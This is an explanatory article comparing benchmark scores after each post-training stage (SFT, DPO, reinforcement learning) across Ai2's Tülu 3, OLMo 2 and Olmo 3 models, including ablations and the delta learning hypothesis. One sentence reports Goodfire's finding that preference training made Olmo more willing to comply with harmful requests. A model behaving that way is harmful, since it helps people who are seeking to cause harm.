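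At 8B, training with verifiable rewards added 3.3 points on GSM8K (about 44 of its 1,319 test problems), 1.7 on MATH and 1.3 on IFEval. These three targeted benchmarks gained 6.3 points in total, while the other eight capability benchmarks together gained 0.1. The 70B model shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, with a total gain of 1.3 points on the three targeted benchmarks and a total loss of 0.1 on the rest. Its GSM8K score did not change, probably because it was already close to the maximum.

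The preference stage had broader effects, though less broad than the averages suggest. At 8B, the largest gain was 21.1 points on AlpacaEval 2. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose by 9.3. Scores on the six remaining capability benchmarks, excluding GSM8K, MATH and IFEval, fell by 3.2 points in total, mostly because of lower scores on code. GPT-4o had chosen the winning answers in the training pairs partly for truthfulness, and AlpacaEval 2 also relies on a judge model, so some of the 21.1-point gain may reflect agreement between the two judges.

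The gain in maths is harder to explain. The preference stage raised the 8B model's MATH score by 10.5 points, six times as much as RLVR did, even though GPT-4o rated the answers without a program to check them. Many of the chosen answers may have come from stronger models, so that the 8B model learned better solutions from them. Or it may have learned to present answers in a form that the benchmark accepts.

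The 405B version, which Ai2 announced on 30 January 2025, is the exception. Its preference stage lowered the MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, and RLVR then raised it to 67.3. Lambert and colleagues used only the MATH training set for RLVR this time, because GSM8K was nearly saturated and the constrained instructions had not helped much in early runs. MATH improved by more than 5 points within 25 steps and was still rising when they ran out of compute and stopped after 75. MATH accounts for 7.4 of the 9.3 points RLVR added across all nine capability benchmarks.

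Tülu 3 does not explain the earlier fall. For the 70B model, it suggests that UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, may have been less useful than Tülu 3's own preference data because weaker models had written most of UltraFeedback's answers. Something similar could have happened at 405B, where the model was probably better at maths than many of the models that supplied its preference pairs. But the 405B result comes from a single run, and nobody repeated it with answers from stronger models.

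### OLMo 2 and the repeated rounds at 13B

Walsh and colleagues tested whether the Tülu 3 recipe carries over from Llama 3.1 to OLMo 2, a base model whose pretraining data is public, and made few changes for the 7B and 13B models. Because OLMo 2 was meant for English, they tried removing the multilingual data from the SFT mix, but the average score dropped by about half a point, so they kept most of the mix. They generated new preference pairs, 366,700 for the 7B model and 377,700 for the 13B, using only early versions of OLMo 2 and models whose licences permitted it. OLMo 2 also needed higher learning rates than Llama 3.1, and the 7B model's DPO rate was twice that of Tülu 3 8B.

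| Benchmark | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average with safety | 36.9 → 40.6 → 42.7 | 51.4 → 55.9 → 56.5 | 56.6 → 62.0 → 63.4 | 61.7 → 68.8 → 68.8 |
| Average without safety | 30.7 → 35.1 → 37.7 | 46.6 → 51.7 → 52.4 | 52.4 → 58.9 → 60.5 | 58.1 → 66.2 → 66.9 |
| GSM8K | 52.1 → 59.0 → 68.3 | 74.6 → 82.6 → 85.1 | 76.3 → 82.3 → 87.4 | 78.4 → 85.7 → 87.6 |
| MATH | 13.2 → 14.1 → 20.7 | 25.3 → 30.3 → 32.5 | 29.5 → 35.2 → 39.2 | 35.9 → 46.8 → 49.7 |
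| IFEval | 50.5 → 67.1 → 70.1 | 66.9 → 73.0 → 72.3 | 68.6 → 80.2 → 82.6 | 72.4 → 83.8 → 85.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 2.4 → 9.5 → 9.1 | 10.2 → 27.9 → 29.1 | 11.5 → 38.3 → 39.5 | 16.9 → 44.1 → 42.8 |

At 32B, the published average stays at 68.8 after RLVR because a lower safety score cancelled a slight rise in capability scores.

The 13B OLMo 2 model went through three rounds of reinforcement learning. The first used the full mixture of prompts, after which the model scored lower on GSM8K and MATH than an earlier development version. Walsh and colleagues therefore ran a second round on GSM8K alone, which raised that score, and a third on MATH alone, which raised both scores. They restarted the value network from the reward model each time. They lowered the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 0.03 for the second round and returned it to 0.1 for the third. If each round measured the KL penalty from its own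 starting model, as is usual, three rounds allowed the model to move further from its original starting point than one round would have.

The 13B model gained 5.1 points on GSM8K and 4.0 on MATH over the three rounds of RLVR, while the 7B model gained 2.5 and 2.2 from its single round. This suggests that one round left room for improvement. The evidence is weak because the models differ in size and the team added the extra rounds because of a low score on these benchmarks.

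The next table shows the average change per benchmark in each stage, separating GSM8K, MATH and IFEval from the other capability tests.

| Model | Three targeted tests: DPO | Three targeted tests: RLVR | Other tests: DPO | Other tests: RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | +9.0 | +2.1 | +3.4 | 0.0 |
| Tülu 3 70B | +3.8 | +0.4 | +4.3 | 0.0 |
| Tülu 3 405B | −0.1 | +3.2 | +4.0 | −0.1 |
| OLMo 2 1B | +8.1 | +6.3 | +2.6 | +0.8 |
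| OLMo 2 7B | +6.4 | +1.3 | +4.5 | +0.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B | +7.8 | +3.8 | +5.8 | +0.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | +9.9 | +2.2 | +7.2 | −0.1 |

Except at 405B, the preference stage raised scores more than RLVR did, even on the tests that RLVR targeted. Those gains were also easier to make, because the preference stage came first, when there were more errors to correct. On other tests, RLVR had little effect in either direction. The clearest spillover was in the three smaller OLMo 2 models, at less than a point per benchmark.

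### From PPO to GRPO

For OLMo 2 32B, Ai2 replaced PPO with GRPO, using 16 sampled answers per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.1. Walsh and colleagues also used GRPO at 1B. Because GRPO has no value network to initialise, RLVR no longer needs a reward model trained on preference pairs. This removes that practical reason for preparing the pairs first.

The 32B scores cannot show whether GRPO works better, because other parts of the recipe changed too. *OLMo 2 32B* (2025) reports that Ai2 removed training answers that mentioned a knowledge cutoff date. It also kept only those synthetic maths problems for which a majority of five generated solutions agreed on the answer. These changes affected the SFT checkpoint and every later checkpoint trained from it.

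Tülu 3.1 8B, from February 2025, allows a cleaner comparison because it starts from the same DPO checkpoint as Tülu 3 8B and differs only in the final stage. Ai2's model card, *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3.1 8B*, describes the improvement as substantial and across the board, while *Welcome to Open Instruct*, Ai2's guide to its training code, claims better results in almost all of Ai2's evaluations. Ai2 also tuned the settings further, so GRPO alone does not account for the improvement. Still, the result means that the 0.4-point rise in Tülu 3 8B's average understates what verifiable rewards could add to that DPO checkpoint.

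These scores are all out of date, but the differences between one checkpoint and the next are still useful. Even in March 2025, OLMo 2 32B was well behind the best open-weight models of its size. Lambert compared it with Google's Gemma 3 27B in *Gemma 3, OLMo 2 32B, and the growing potential of open-source AI*, an Interconnects newsletter post from that month. The two models had very similar scores after pretraining, but Gemma's were far higher after post-training. Better post-training was clearly possible, and a stage that added little in Ai2's recipe might add more in another.

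### Scores on tests held back during development

Lambert and colleagues set aside a second group of benchmarks and did not look at the results while developing Tülu 3. One of these, DeepMind Mathematics, covers 56 types of problem and does not require answers in MATH's notation. Another, IFEval-OOD, works like IFEval but has 52 new constraints, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. Walsh and colleagues tested OLMo 2 on most of the same benchmarks but left out code, so the averages for the two families cover different tests.

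| Model | Average | DeepMind Mathematics | IFEval-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 29.9 → 31.9 → 32.4 | 32.3 → 33.0 → 35.4 | 17.6 → 23.9 → 24.3 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 41.0 → 44.4 → 44.4 | 49.7 → 49.4 → 49.8 | 26.8 → 26.4 → 27.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 29.8 → 31.8 → 32.2 | 19.0 → 17.7 → 19.1 | 16.2 → 17.3 → 18.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 33.0 → 35.5 → 35.2 | 27.1 → 25.4 → 26.8 | 16.6 → 18.0 → 18.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 39.3 → 43.8 → 44.9 | 33.4 → 34.5 → 34.7 | 20.4 → 26.8 → 33.1 |

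The preference stage raised the average by 2.0 to 4.5 points, so it also helped on tests that had not guided development. RLVR changed the average by between −0.3 and +1.1 points. The largest gain, at 32B, came entirely from IFEval-OOD, which rose by 6.3 points. This is the best sign in these models that training on checkable instructions can help with unfamiliar ones, although the other four models improved by only 0.4 to 1.4 points on that test.

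The maths results are less encouraging. Between SFT and the final model, OLMo 2 13B gained 9.7 points on MATH but lost 0.3 on DeepMind Mathematics. OLMo 2 7B gained 7.2 points on MATH and only 0.1 on DeepMind Mathematics. Lambert and colleagues concluded that they had partly overfitted to MATH. They noticed that their models wrote in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, even where the question did not call for it, which interfered with the reasoning and caused the scoring program to miss answers. The DeepMind scores may therefore understate what the models learned, just as the MATH scores overstate it. In both OLMo 2 models, preference training lowered the DeepMind score and RLVR roughly restored it. On DeepMind Mathematics, Tülu 3 8B gained more from RLVR (2.4 points) than from preference training (0.7), whereas on MATH it gained more from preference training.

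Some of these tests are small, so a drop of a few points may not reflect a loss of skill. Tülu 3 8B's score on a set of 148 hard coding problems fell from 11.5 to 9.5 to 7.4 over the three stages, a drop of about three problems from each stage to the next.

### Reading checkpoints as evidence

Comparing two successive checkpoints gives the net change over a stage, but it is uncertain how much of that change would recur in another run. When Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT with different random seeds, the 8B averages ranged from 59.8 to 60.1 and the 70B averages from 70.0 to 72.6. They kept the best run at each size. RLVR runs that start from one fixed checkpoint and take small steps probably vary less, but the 0.1 points RLVR added to the 70B average are too few to count as an effect. The GSM8K gains at 8B and 13B are much more convincing.

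The choice of checkpoint also affects the result. During RLVR, Lambert and colleagues tested the 8B model every 100 steps and the 70B model every 40. For the final 8B model, they picked the checkpoint with the best overall performance on MATH and IFEval. Picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to exaggerate improvement. If ten equally good checkpoints had scores with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the highest score would on average be almost half a point too high. The earlier stages have the same problem, because the team also chose its SFT and preference data by their effect on the development benchmarks. The tests held back during development offer some protection.

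Selecting which checkpoint to release may also hide losses on other tests. Some 8B runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K and 84.8 on IFEval, well above the released model, but they tended to do worse on other tests and so had lower averages. The released checkpoint shows that RLVR can improve the targeted skills with little loss elsewhere, but not that it usually does.

The preference stage introduced new prompts and answers from other models as well as a new loss, so the difference between checkpoints does not isolate the effect of the training objective. Lambert and colleagues found that the average score was still rising when they had used all of their SFT data, and they had held prompts back for the preference stage. More SFT on those prompts might therefore have produced some of the improvement seen after DPO.

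Most importantly, the checkpoints cover only one order of training stages, and the gain from each stage may depend on that order. Suppose that preference training alone would raise a GSM8K score from 76 to 84, that verifiable rewards alone would raise it to 86, and that both together would raise it to 88 in either order, perhaps because they correct the same careless mistakes. Preference training would then add 8 points if it came first but 2 if it came second, while verifiable rewards would add 10 or 4. Tülu 3 8B's actual scores, which rose from 76.2 to 84.3 to 87.6, are compatible with this case, and equally with one where verifiable rewards achieve little unless preference training comes first.

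## Olmo 3: capability scores after each stage

Olmo 3 keeps the order of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 (SFT, then preferences, then reinforcement learning), but the preference stage is now meant mainly to improve reasoning, and the reinforcement learning stage runs far longer and covers more kinds of task. An LM judge sets the reward for some of these tasks, so the rewards are no longer all verifiable. Both stages raised the average capability score in all four models (Think and Instruct, each at 7B and 32B). In three of the four, however, reinforcement learning lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score that the preference stage had raised, and in the 32B Think model it eventually removed the whole gain.

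### The Think and Instruct pipelines

Think, the long-reasoning branch, starts its SFT stage from the base model and uses about 2.3 million examples, about 38% of them maths problems. Most of the reasoning in the examples comes from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. Ettinger and colleagues trained several versions at different learning rates and merged the weights of two of them into the final SFT checkpoint. They then trained the model on 200,000 preference pairs before applying reinforcement learning on 104,869 prompts, with answers of up to 32,000 tokens.

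Instruct, which answers directly, starts its SFT stage from Think's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model, because doing so raised an intermediate 7B model's average from 44.5 to 47.8. This stage uses about 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces, including some 228,000 on using tools such as web search. Preference tuning then uses 259,922 pairs, and reinforcement learning uses 171,950 prompts. Because Instruct builds on Think's SFT stage, the two pipelines are not independent tests of the recipe.

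Compute has shifted heavily towards reinforcement learning, the last stage. For Think 32B, a full sweep of DPO learning rates took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs for each run. The first reinforcement learning run took about five days. The team continued it for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and released the result as Olmo 3.1 in December 2025. The extension used about 113,000 GPU-hours, roughly 40 times as many as the RLVR stage of Tülu 3 70B.

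### Learning from the difference between two answers

Developers had mostly treated preference training as a way to match human preferences, and most teams building open reasoning models left it out. Ettinger and colleagues included it because their SFT model got worse when they trained it further to imitate reasoning from Qwen3 32B, one of the few strong models whose reasoning was openly available.

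In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) had suggested another use for such answers. They proposed that a preference pair can improve a model even if the chosen answer is no better than what the model already writes, as long as the rejected answer is worse in some relevant way. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers.

The first test used bold headings, which are easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs in which three headings beat two raised it to 81.1, with the model turning almost every word into a heading. When the labels were swapped, the average fell to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it barely changed. DPO moved the model in the direction of the difference between the answers, far beyond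 either example. This is possible because its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers.

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. There a model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the true one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of that angle for the student, the teacher that supplies chosen labels and the teacher that supplies rejected ones. Training pushes the student along $v$, the chosen teacher's direction minus the rejected teacher's. The part of $v$ that points towards the truth is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the first teacher is the better one, however bad both are. The student can improve if

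$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 \langle e_0, e_v \rangle > 0$$

Here $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student's direction and of $v$ that are perpendicular to the truth, so they represent errors. The first term is the useful signal, and it shrinks as the student improves. The second term does harm when the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's own mistakes. In a high-dimensional space, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so this term is close to zero. Even then, training too long makes the student absorb the teachers' errors, so there is an optimal stopping point.

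Real language models learn from overlapping text and often from each other's output, so their errors are probably related. The proof explains how the method could work, but the support for using it on language models comes from experiments.

In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues started from Tülu 3's 8B SFT checkpoint, which averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. Training on Tülu 3's own preference data raised the average to 63.0. Training instead on pairs that always preferred Qwen 2.5 3B's answer to Qwen 2.5 1.5B's raised it to 63.4. These pairs needed no judge, which saved around $10,000 in GPT-4o ratings, and the 3B model was about as capable overall as the 8B model being trained.

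The experiment also helps explain why Tülu 3's preference stage improved maths although no program had checked the answers. Geng and colleagues made preference pairs from two models that score 66.2 and 39.2 on GSM8K, both below Tülu's 76.0. DPO on these pairs still raised Tülu's score to 79.8, so copying a stronger model's solutions cannot be the main reason for the improvement. Tülu 3's original pairs raised the score to 84.2, so stronger answers or better labels may also help.

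Results improved as the quality gap between the paired answers grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Training on pairs of answers from Qwen 2.5 72B and its 32B or 14B version made the Tülu model worse. During those runs, the probabilities of both answers fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially damaging when both answers are much better than the Tülu model's own, because the model then learns to avoid good behaviour.

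### Testing the method on Olmo 3

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters. The pairs for Think include both models' reasoning, while those for Instruct do not. The team filtered the chosen answers, removing, for example, those in which the model named its developer. They left the rejected answers unfiltered because mistakes there might add useful contrast.

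They then compared two uses of the same chosen answers, starting from a development version of the 7B Think SFT model.

| Model | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 70.3 | 58.8 | 79.7 |
| More SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3 32B, source of chosen answers | 83.2 | 71.0 | 87.4 |
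| Qwen3 0.6B, source of rejected answers | 35.1 | 15.2 | 62.3 |

SFT lowered all ten scores. DPO raised seven and lowered three, of which IFEval fell the most. Both runs used the same chosen answers, so the rejected answers must have contributed to the difference.

This is a fairly loose test of the original hypothesis. Geng and colleagues were studying chosen answers no better than the student's, but Qwen3 32B scored almost 13 points higher than the Olmo checkpoint. SFT on a stronger model's answers had helped in their Tülu experiments. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that it failed here because the new answers were weaker than those the model had already learned from. Other possible causes are a clash between two styles of reasoning and the tendency of SFT on fixed texts to disturb earlier learning. The test shows that the contrast between chosen and rejected answers can improve a model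 even when imitating the chosen answers no longer does, but not that a weak teacher would have been enough for a model this capable.

DPO also raised the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in up to 32 attempts. The model could therefore solve more problems within that limit, not just give its existing correct answers more consistently, and this should help the reinforcement learning that follows.

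For Instruct, Olmo 3 also tried to update the older method, in which a GPT model judges answers from a pool of models. A development 7B checkpoint averaged 51.9 after SFT and 55.5 after training on OLMo 2's preference data. Using a newer judge and newer models in the pool didn't help (55.4), probably because every model in the pool was now good, so the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed. Including weak models in each comparison raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the lowest-rated answer raised it to 57.4.

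Training on pairs of large-model and small-model answers alone gave a score of 57.6, and adding the judged pairs raised it to 60.4. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the two sources complement each other. But about 70% of that improvement came from one of the nine benchmarks, BigBenchHard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. The average gain on the other eight was 1.0 point.

Scores on AlpacaEval 2 and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while AIME 2024 scores kept improving with more. The team therefore tuned the number of pairs as well as the learning rate. The research company Goodfire also found that preference training on this data made Olmo more willing to comply with harmful requests, as Ai2 reported in September 2026.

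### Reinforcement learning with verifiers and a judge

The last stage uses four kinds of prompt.

| Kind of prompt | Think | Instruct | How the answer earns its reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 30,186 | 64,000 | A program compares it with the correct answer |
| Code | 23,110 | 20,000 | A program runs it against tests |
| Instruction following | 30,186 | 38,000 | Code checks that it meets every constraint |
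| Chat | 21,387 | 49,950 | Qwen3 32B gives it a score from 0 to 1 |

The maths verifier uses algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions. An instruction may contain up to five constraints, and an answer that breaks any of them gets no reward. For chat, the judge receives a reference answer if the prompt has one, as exam questions do, and otherwise scores the response without one. About a fifth of Think's prompts and 29% of Instruct's therefore have no verifier. Qwen3 32B also wrote most of the chosen answers in the preference stage, so the same model influences the chat data in both stages.

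To avoid wasting compute on easy problems, the team had the 7B Think DPO model answer each prompt eight times and dropped the prompts it got right more than five times. They reused the filtered set for the 32B model. One training step still took about 1,000 seconds, nearly all of it spent generating answers. For the 32B model, 20 machines generated answers while 8 updated the weights.

The algorithm is GRPO with most of the changes from *DAPO* and Dr. GRPO. Those two differ on whether to divide by the standard deviation, and Ettinger and colleagues followed Dr. GRPO in leaving the division out. They also found a more efficient way to fill each batch with useful groups, and corrected for small differences between the probabilities computed by the generation and training software.

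*Olmo 3* also drops the KL penalty, as *DAPO* and Dr. GRPO had, and reports that this caused neither instability nor over-optimisation. But Olmo 3's RL starts from a DPO checkpoint, and nothing in the objective keeps the model close to it, so RL could undo some of the effects of preference training. The chat prompts help preserve some of those effects, but only for qualities that the judge rewards.

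### Scores by stage

The table gives scores after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. Think 32B has a fourth score, for Olmo 3.1, after the team extended reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps. The first row averages the 16 capability benchmarks that all four models share, excluding safety and tool use. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and PopQA consists of short factual questions, many about obscure subjects.

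| Benchmark | Think 7B | Think 32B | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 | 61.9 → 64.1 → 66.9 | 70.0 → 72.1 → 73.7 → 75.9 | 38.3 → 46.1 → 50.7 | 47.7 → 58.8 → 64.7 |
| MATH | 94.4 → 92.4 → 95.1 | 95.6 → 95.9 → 96.1 → 96.2 | 65.1 → 79.6 → 87.3 | 74.4 → 86.6 → 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 → 62.7 → 64.6 | 66.2 → 70.7 → 72.5 → 78.1 | 7.2 → 20.4 → 32.5 | 8.2 → 23.3 → 57.9 |
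| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 → 75.1 → 75.2 | 75.8 → 81.9 → 83.5 → 83.3 | 20.0 → 18.8 → 29.5 | 35.4 → 49.6 → 54.7 |
| IFEval | 77.9 → 75.9 → 88.2 | 83.9 → 80.6 → 89.0 → 93.8 | 81.7 → 82.0 → 85.6 | 87.7 → 87.3 → 88.8 |
| IFBench | 30.0 → 28.3 → 41.6 | 37.0 → 34.4 → 47.6 → 68.1 | 27.4 → 29.3 → 32.3 | 29.7 → 36.3 → 39.7 |
| PopQA | 20.8 → 24.7 → 23.7 | 33.1 → 37.0 → 31.9 → 30.9 | 16.5 → 20.7 → 14.1 | 23.7 → 28.5 → 25.0 |
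| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 | 69.1 → 78.6 → 74.2 → 69.1 | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 |

In all seven of Ai2's earlier models, the preference stage raised the average score more than reinforcement learning did. The same is true of both Instruct models, and of Think 32B after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. After 2,300 steps, however, reinforcement learning had added 3.8 points to Think 32B's average, compared with 2.1 from DPO. Scores were still rising when the Olmo 3.1 run ended for lack of compute. Short runs may therefore be part of the reason verifiable rewards looked weak in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2.

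The stages improve different skills, which the averages do not show. The next table groups the benchmarks by skill and gives the mean change per benchmark in each stage.

| Model | Maths, reasoning and code (10): DPO | RL | Instruction following (2): DPO | RL | Knowledge (3): DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | +2.5 | +1.8 | −1.9 | +12.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |
| Think 32B, 750 steps | +2.4 | +1.3 | −3.0 | +10.8 | +1.9 | −1.5 |
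| Think 32B, 2,300 steps | +2.4 | +2.9 | −3.0 | +23.5 | +1.9 | −1.9 |
| Instruct 7B | +8.8 | +7.3 | +1.1 | +3.3 | +4.7 | −1.4 |
| Instruct 32B | +13.0 | +10.3 | +3.1 | +2.5 | +4.8 | −1.3 |

For Think 32B, IFEval and IFBench account for more than three quarters of the total gain from reinforcement learning across the 16 benchmarks. Part of that gain was recovery, because DPO had lowered both scores before reinforcement learning raised them above their earlier levels. The size of the IFEval drop is uncertain because Ettinger and colleagues also report a second pair of scores for the same two checkpoints, 83.7 and 82.3, which would make the drop 1.4 points instead of 3.3.

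The rise on IFBench is more impressive than the rise on IFEval, because IFBench tests constraints that the model has not practised, whereas IFEval's constraint types appear in the training prompts. The IFBench score rose from 34.4 to 68.1 over the full run. The best comparable result in OLMo 2 was a gain of 6.3 points on unfamiliar constraints. Long training on a wide range of checkable instructions therefore seems to transfer to new ones.

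Think's maths ability comes largely from SFT. The 32B model already scored 66.2 on AIME 2025 after SFT on reasoning from QwQ and R1, and the two later stages together added 11.9 points. The extension contributed 5.6 of those points, which is fewer than two more problems solved on an average attempt because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. However, scores on AIME 2024 and ZebraLogic also rose by about four points each, so the gain is unlikely to be luck.

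Instruct 32B scored 8.2 on AIME 2025 after SFT, 23.3 after DPO and 57.9 after RL. Some of this gain may be the recovery of an ability that the model had learned and then stopped using, which would make it weaker evidence for DPO and RL than its size suggests. Instruct started from Think's SFT checkpoint, and its own SFT stage then trained it to answer without long reasoning. At 7B, the Think checkpoint scored 57.6 on this test, and the Instruct SFT model scored 7.2.

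Answer length probably also plays a part. Ettinger and colleagues note that AIME and MATH scores rise when models write more, so they gave these tests less weight when choosing between otherwise equal checkpoints. During reinforcement learning, the 32B model could write up to 16,000 tokens and gained 34.6 points, while the 7B model could write up to 8,000 tokens and gained 12.1 points. The models also differ in size, so the length limit may explain only part of the gap.

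Ettinger and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without DPO at 7B, and got the best average when they used both.

### The fall in AlpacaEval 2

DPO raised Think 32B's AlpacaEval 2 score from 69.1 after SFT to 78.6. The score fell to 74.2 in the first 750 steps of reinforcement learning and was back at 69.1 by step 2,300. Instruct 32B gained 27.5 points from DPO and then lost 9.9 during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also lowered Instruct 7B's score by 2.4 points, but it raised Think 7B's by 1.5.

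The larger falls are too big to be measurement noise. When Ettinger and colleagues repeated this test on the same model, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.24 points, so the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs would be about 1.75 points. The 7B figures are less noisy because they average three runs, but Think 7B's small rise could still be chance.

Shorter answers alone should not explain the falls in score, because the benchmark corrects for length. It also scores only the final answer, after removing Think's reasoning. But the length correction is statistical and does not cover other features a judge might like, such as formatting, a warmer tone or an extra example.

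DPO may have taught the models a style that the AlpacaEval judge favours. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers, scores 75.6 on AlpacaEval in thinking mode and 67.9 without it. After DPO, the 32B Olmo models scored slightly higher, at 78.6 for Think and 69.7 for Instruct. The Think model trailed Qwen3 32B on 12 of the other 15 capability benchmarks, so its lead on AlpacaEval probably reflects style more than ability. The argument is weaker for the Instruct model, which was ahead on nine of the 15. If much of the gain from DPO came from style, a change in style could also explain much of the later loss.

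Another possible explanation is a trade-off with strict instruction following. When the team trained a 7B model on instruction-following prompts alone, its AlpacaEval score fell as its IFEval score rose, and mixing in the other kinds of prompt prevented this. Over the longer 32B run, AlpacaEval again fell as IFEval rose despite the mixture, so the chat prompts may have only delayed the problem. A model that has learned to satisfy every constraint exactly could plausibly write stiffer answers to ordinary questions. This explanation doesn't fit Instruct 32B, though, whose IFEval score rose by only 1.5 points while its AlpacaEval score dropped by almost ten.

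The PopQA results are harder to explain by a change in style alone. In all four models, DPO raised the score by about four or five points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by between 1.0 and 6.6 points. PopQA doesn't use a judge of style, and its scores vary by less than 0.2 points between runs. But a response is marked correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it, so a model that mentions fewer possibilities can lose points without knowing less. Shorter answers could therefore explain the falls in both PopQA and chat scores, but so could real losses in factual recall and chat quality.

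A change in style seems the more likely explanation for most of the AlpacaEval drop, at least in Think 32B, because it explains both the size of the original gain and its reversal. Settling the question would require blind human comparisons of answers from the DPO and final checkpoints, both of which Ai2 has released.

An effect of preference training disappeared during a long run of reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, even though the run rewarded good chat answers on a fifth of its prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training on a model's own answers preserves older abilities. That holds reasonably well for Olmo 3's broader capabilities, but not for this effect. The team did not run the same 2,300 steps with a KL penalty, so its absence may not be the cause.

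### Ai2's language models since Olmo 3.1

Olmo 3.1 appears to be Ai2's latest general-purpose release with a checkpoint for each of the three stages. Its successor in the main series, the 7B Olmo Hybrid, came out on 5 March 2026. Some of its attention layers, which compare each token with earlier ones, are replaced by recurrent layers, which carry a running summary of the text. According to Ai2 (2026), it matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after training on 49% fewer tokens. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* describes the model's three post-trained checkpoints as experimental. Two stop after SFT and one after DPO, so they offer no new evidence on reinforcement learning.

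On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, five hybrid base models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents them as a tool for studying how models learn, with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. It also demonstrates that post-training can substantially improve the smallest models' maths, but Olmicro is not a new version of the full recipe. The next day, Ai2 released DR Tulu 2, a 4-billion-parameter agent that searches for information and writes research reports. Ai2 says in *Introducing DR Tulu 2* that it trained the agent entirely in simulated search environments.

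A large successor to Olmo 3 may not come soon. Hanna Hajishirzi, who led Olmo, and Ali Farhadi, Ai2's former chief executive, left for Microsoft in March 2026. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* links the departures to Ai2's main funder, which prefers applied AI to expensive work on frontier models.

In a November 2026 talk at Cornell University, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) described a newer pattern used elsewhere, in which developers train a separate specialist model for each domain and then combine them by training a single student model. The student writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities that the specialists assign to them. The specialists still go through older kinds of post-training, so the question of how to order those stages remains relevant.

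## Experiments that add, remove or swap a stage

Ettinger and colleagues tested what reinforcement learning (RL) achieves without a preference stage before it, which cannot be determined from a single pipeline's scores. Using the 7B version of Olmo 3 Think, they ran RL from the SFT checkpoint and separately from the DPO checkpoint, for 1,000 steps each. Including the two starting checkpoints, this gives four models: one with DPO only, one with RL only, one with both and one with neither.

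### Olmo 3 with and without DPO

The test used ten benchmarks, three of which have not been described yet. GPQA is a set of very hard science questions, AGI Eval uses questions from exams such as the SAT, and HumanEvalPlus tests whether a model can write short Python programs.

| Benchmark | SFT | SFT + DPO | SFT + RL | SFT + DPO + RL | RL gain after SFT | RL gain after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
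| Average | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 | +1.8 | +1.4 |
| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 77.9 | +2.5 | +3.1 |
| BigBenchHard | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 86.8 | −0.9 | +3.1 |
| GPQA | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 | −3.1 | +1.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 62.9 | +5.2 | +2.3 |
| AGI Eval | 77.2 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 80.1 | +1.3 | +1.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 | +4.8 | +1.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 73.2 | +0.4 | −1.4 |
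| HumanEvalPlus | 88.2 | 91.4 | 87.9 | 89.9 | −0.3 | −1.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 | +2.9 | −1.7 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 | +4.9 | +6.4 |

Each stage raised the average on its own, and the model with both scored highest. That model scored 74.1, close to the 74.4 it would have reached if the two gains had been fully independent, so they overlapped very little. The Tülu 3 checkpoints left open whether verifiable rewards achieve much without preference training first. They did for this model, although DPO alone still scored higher than 1,000 steps of RL alone and used far less compute.

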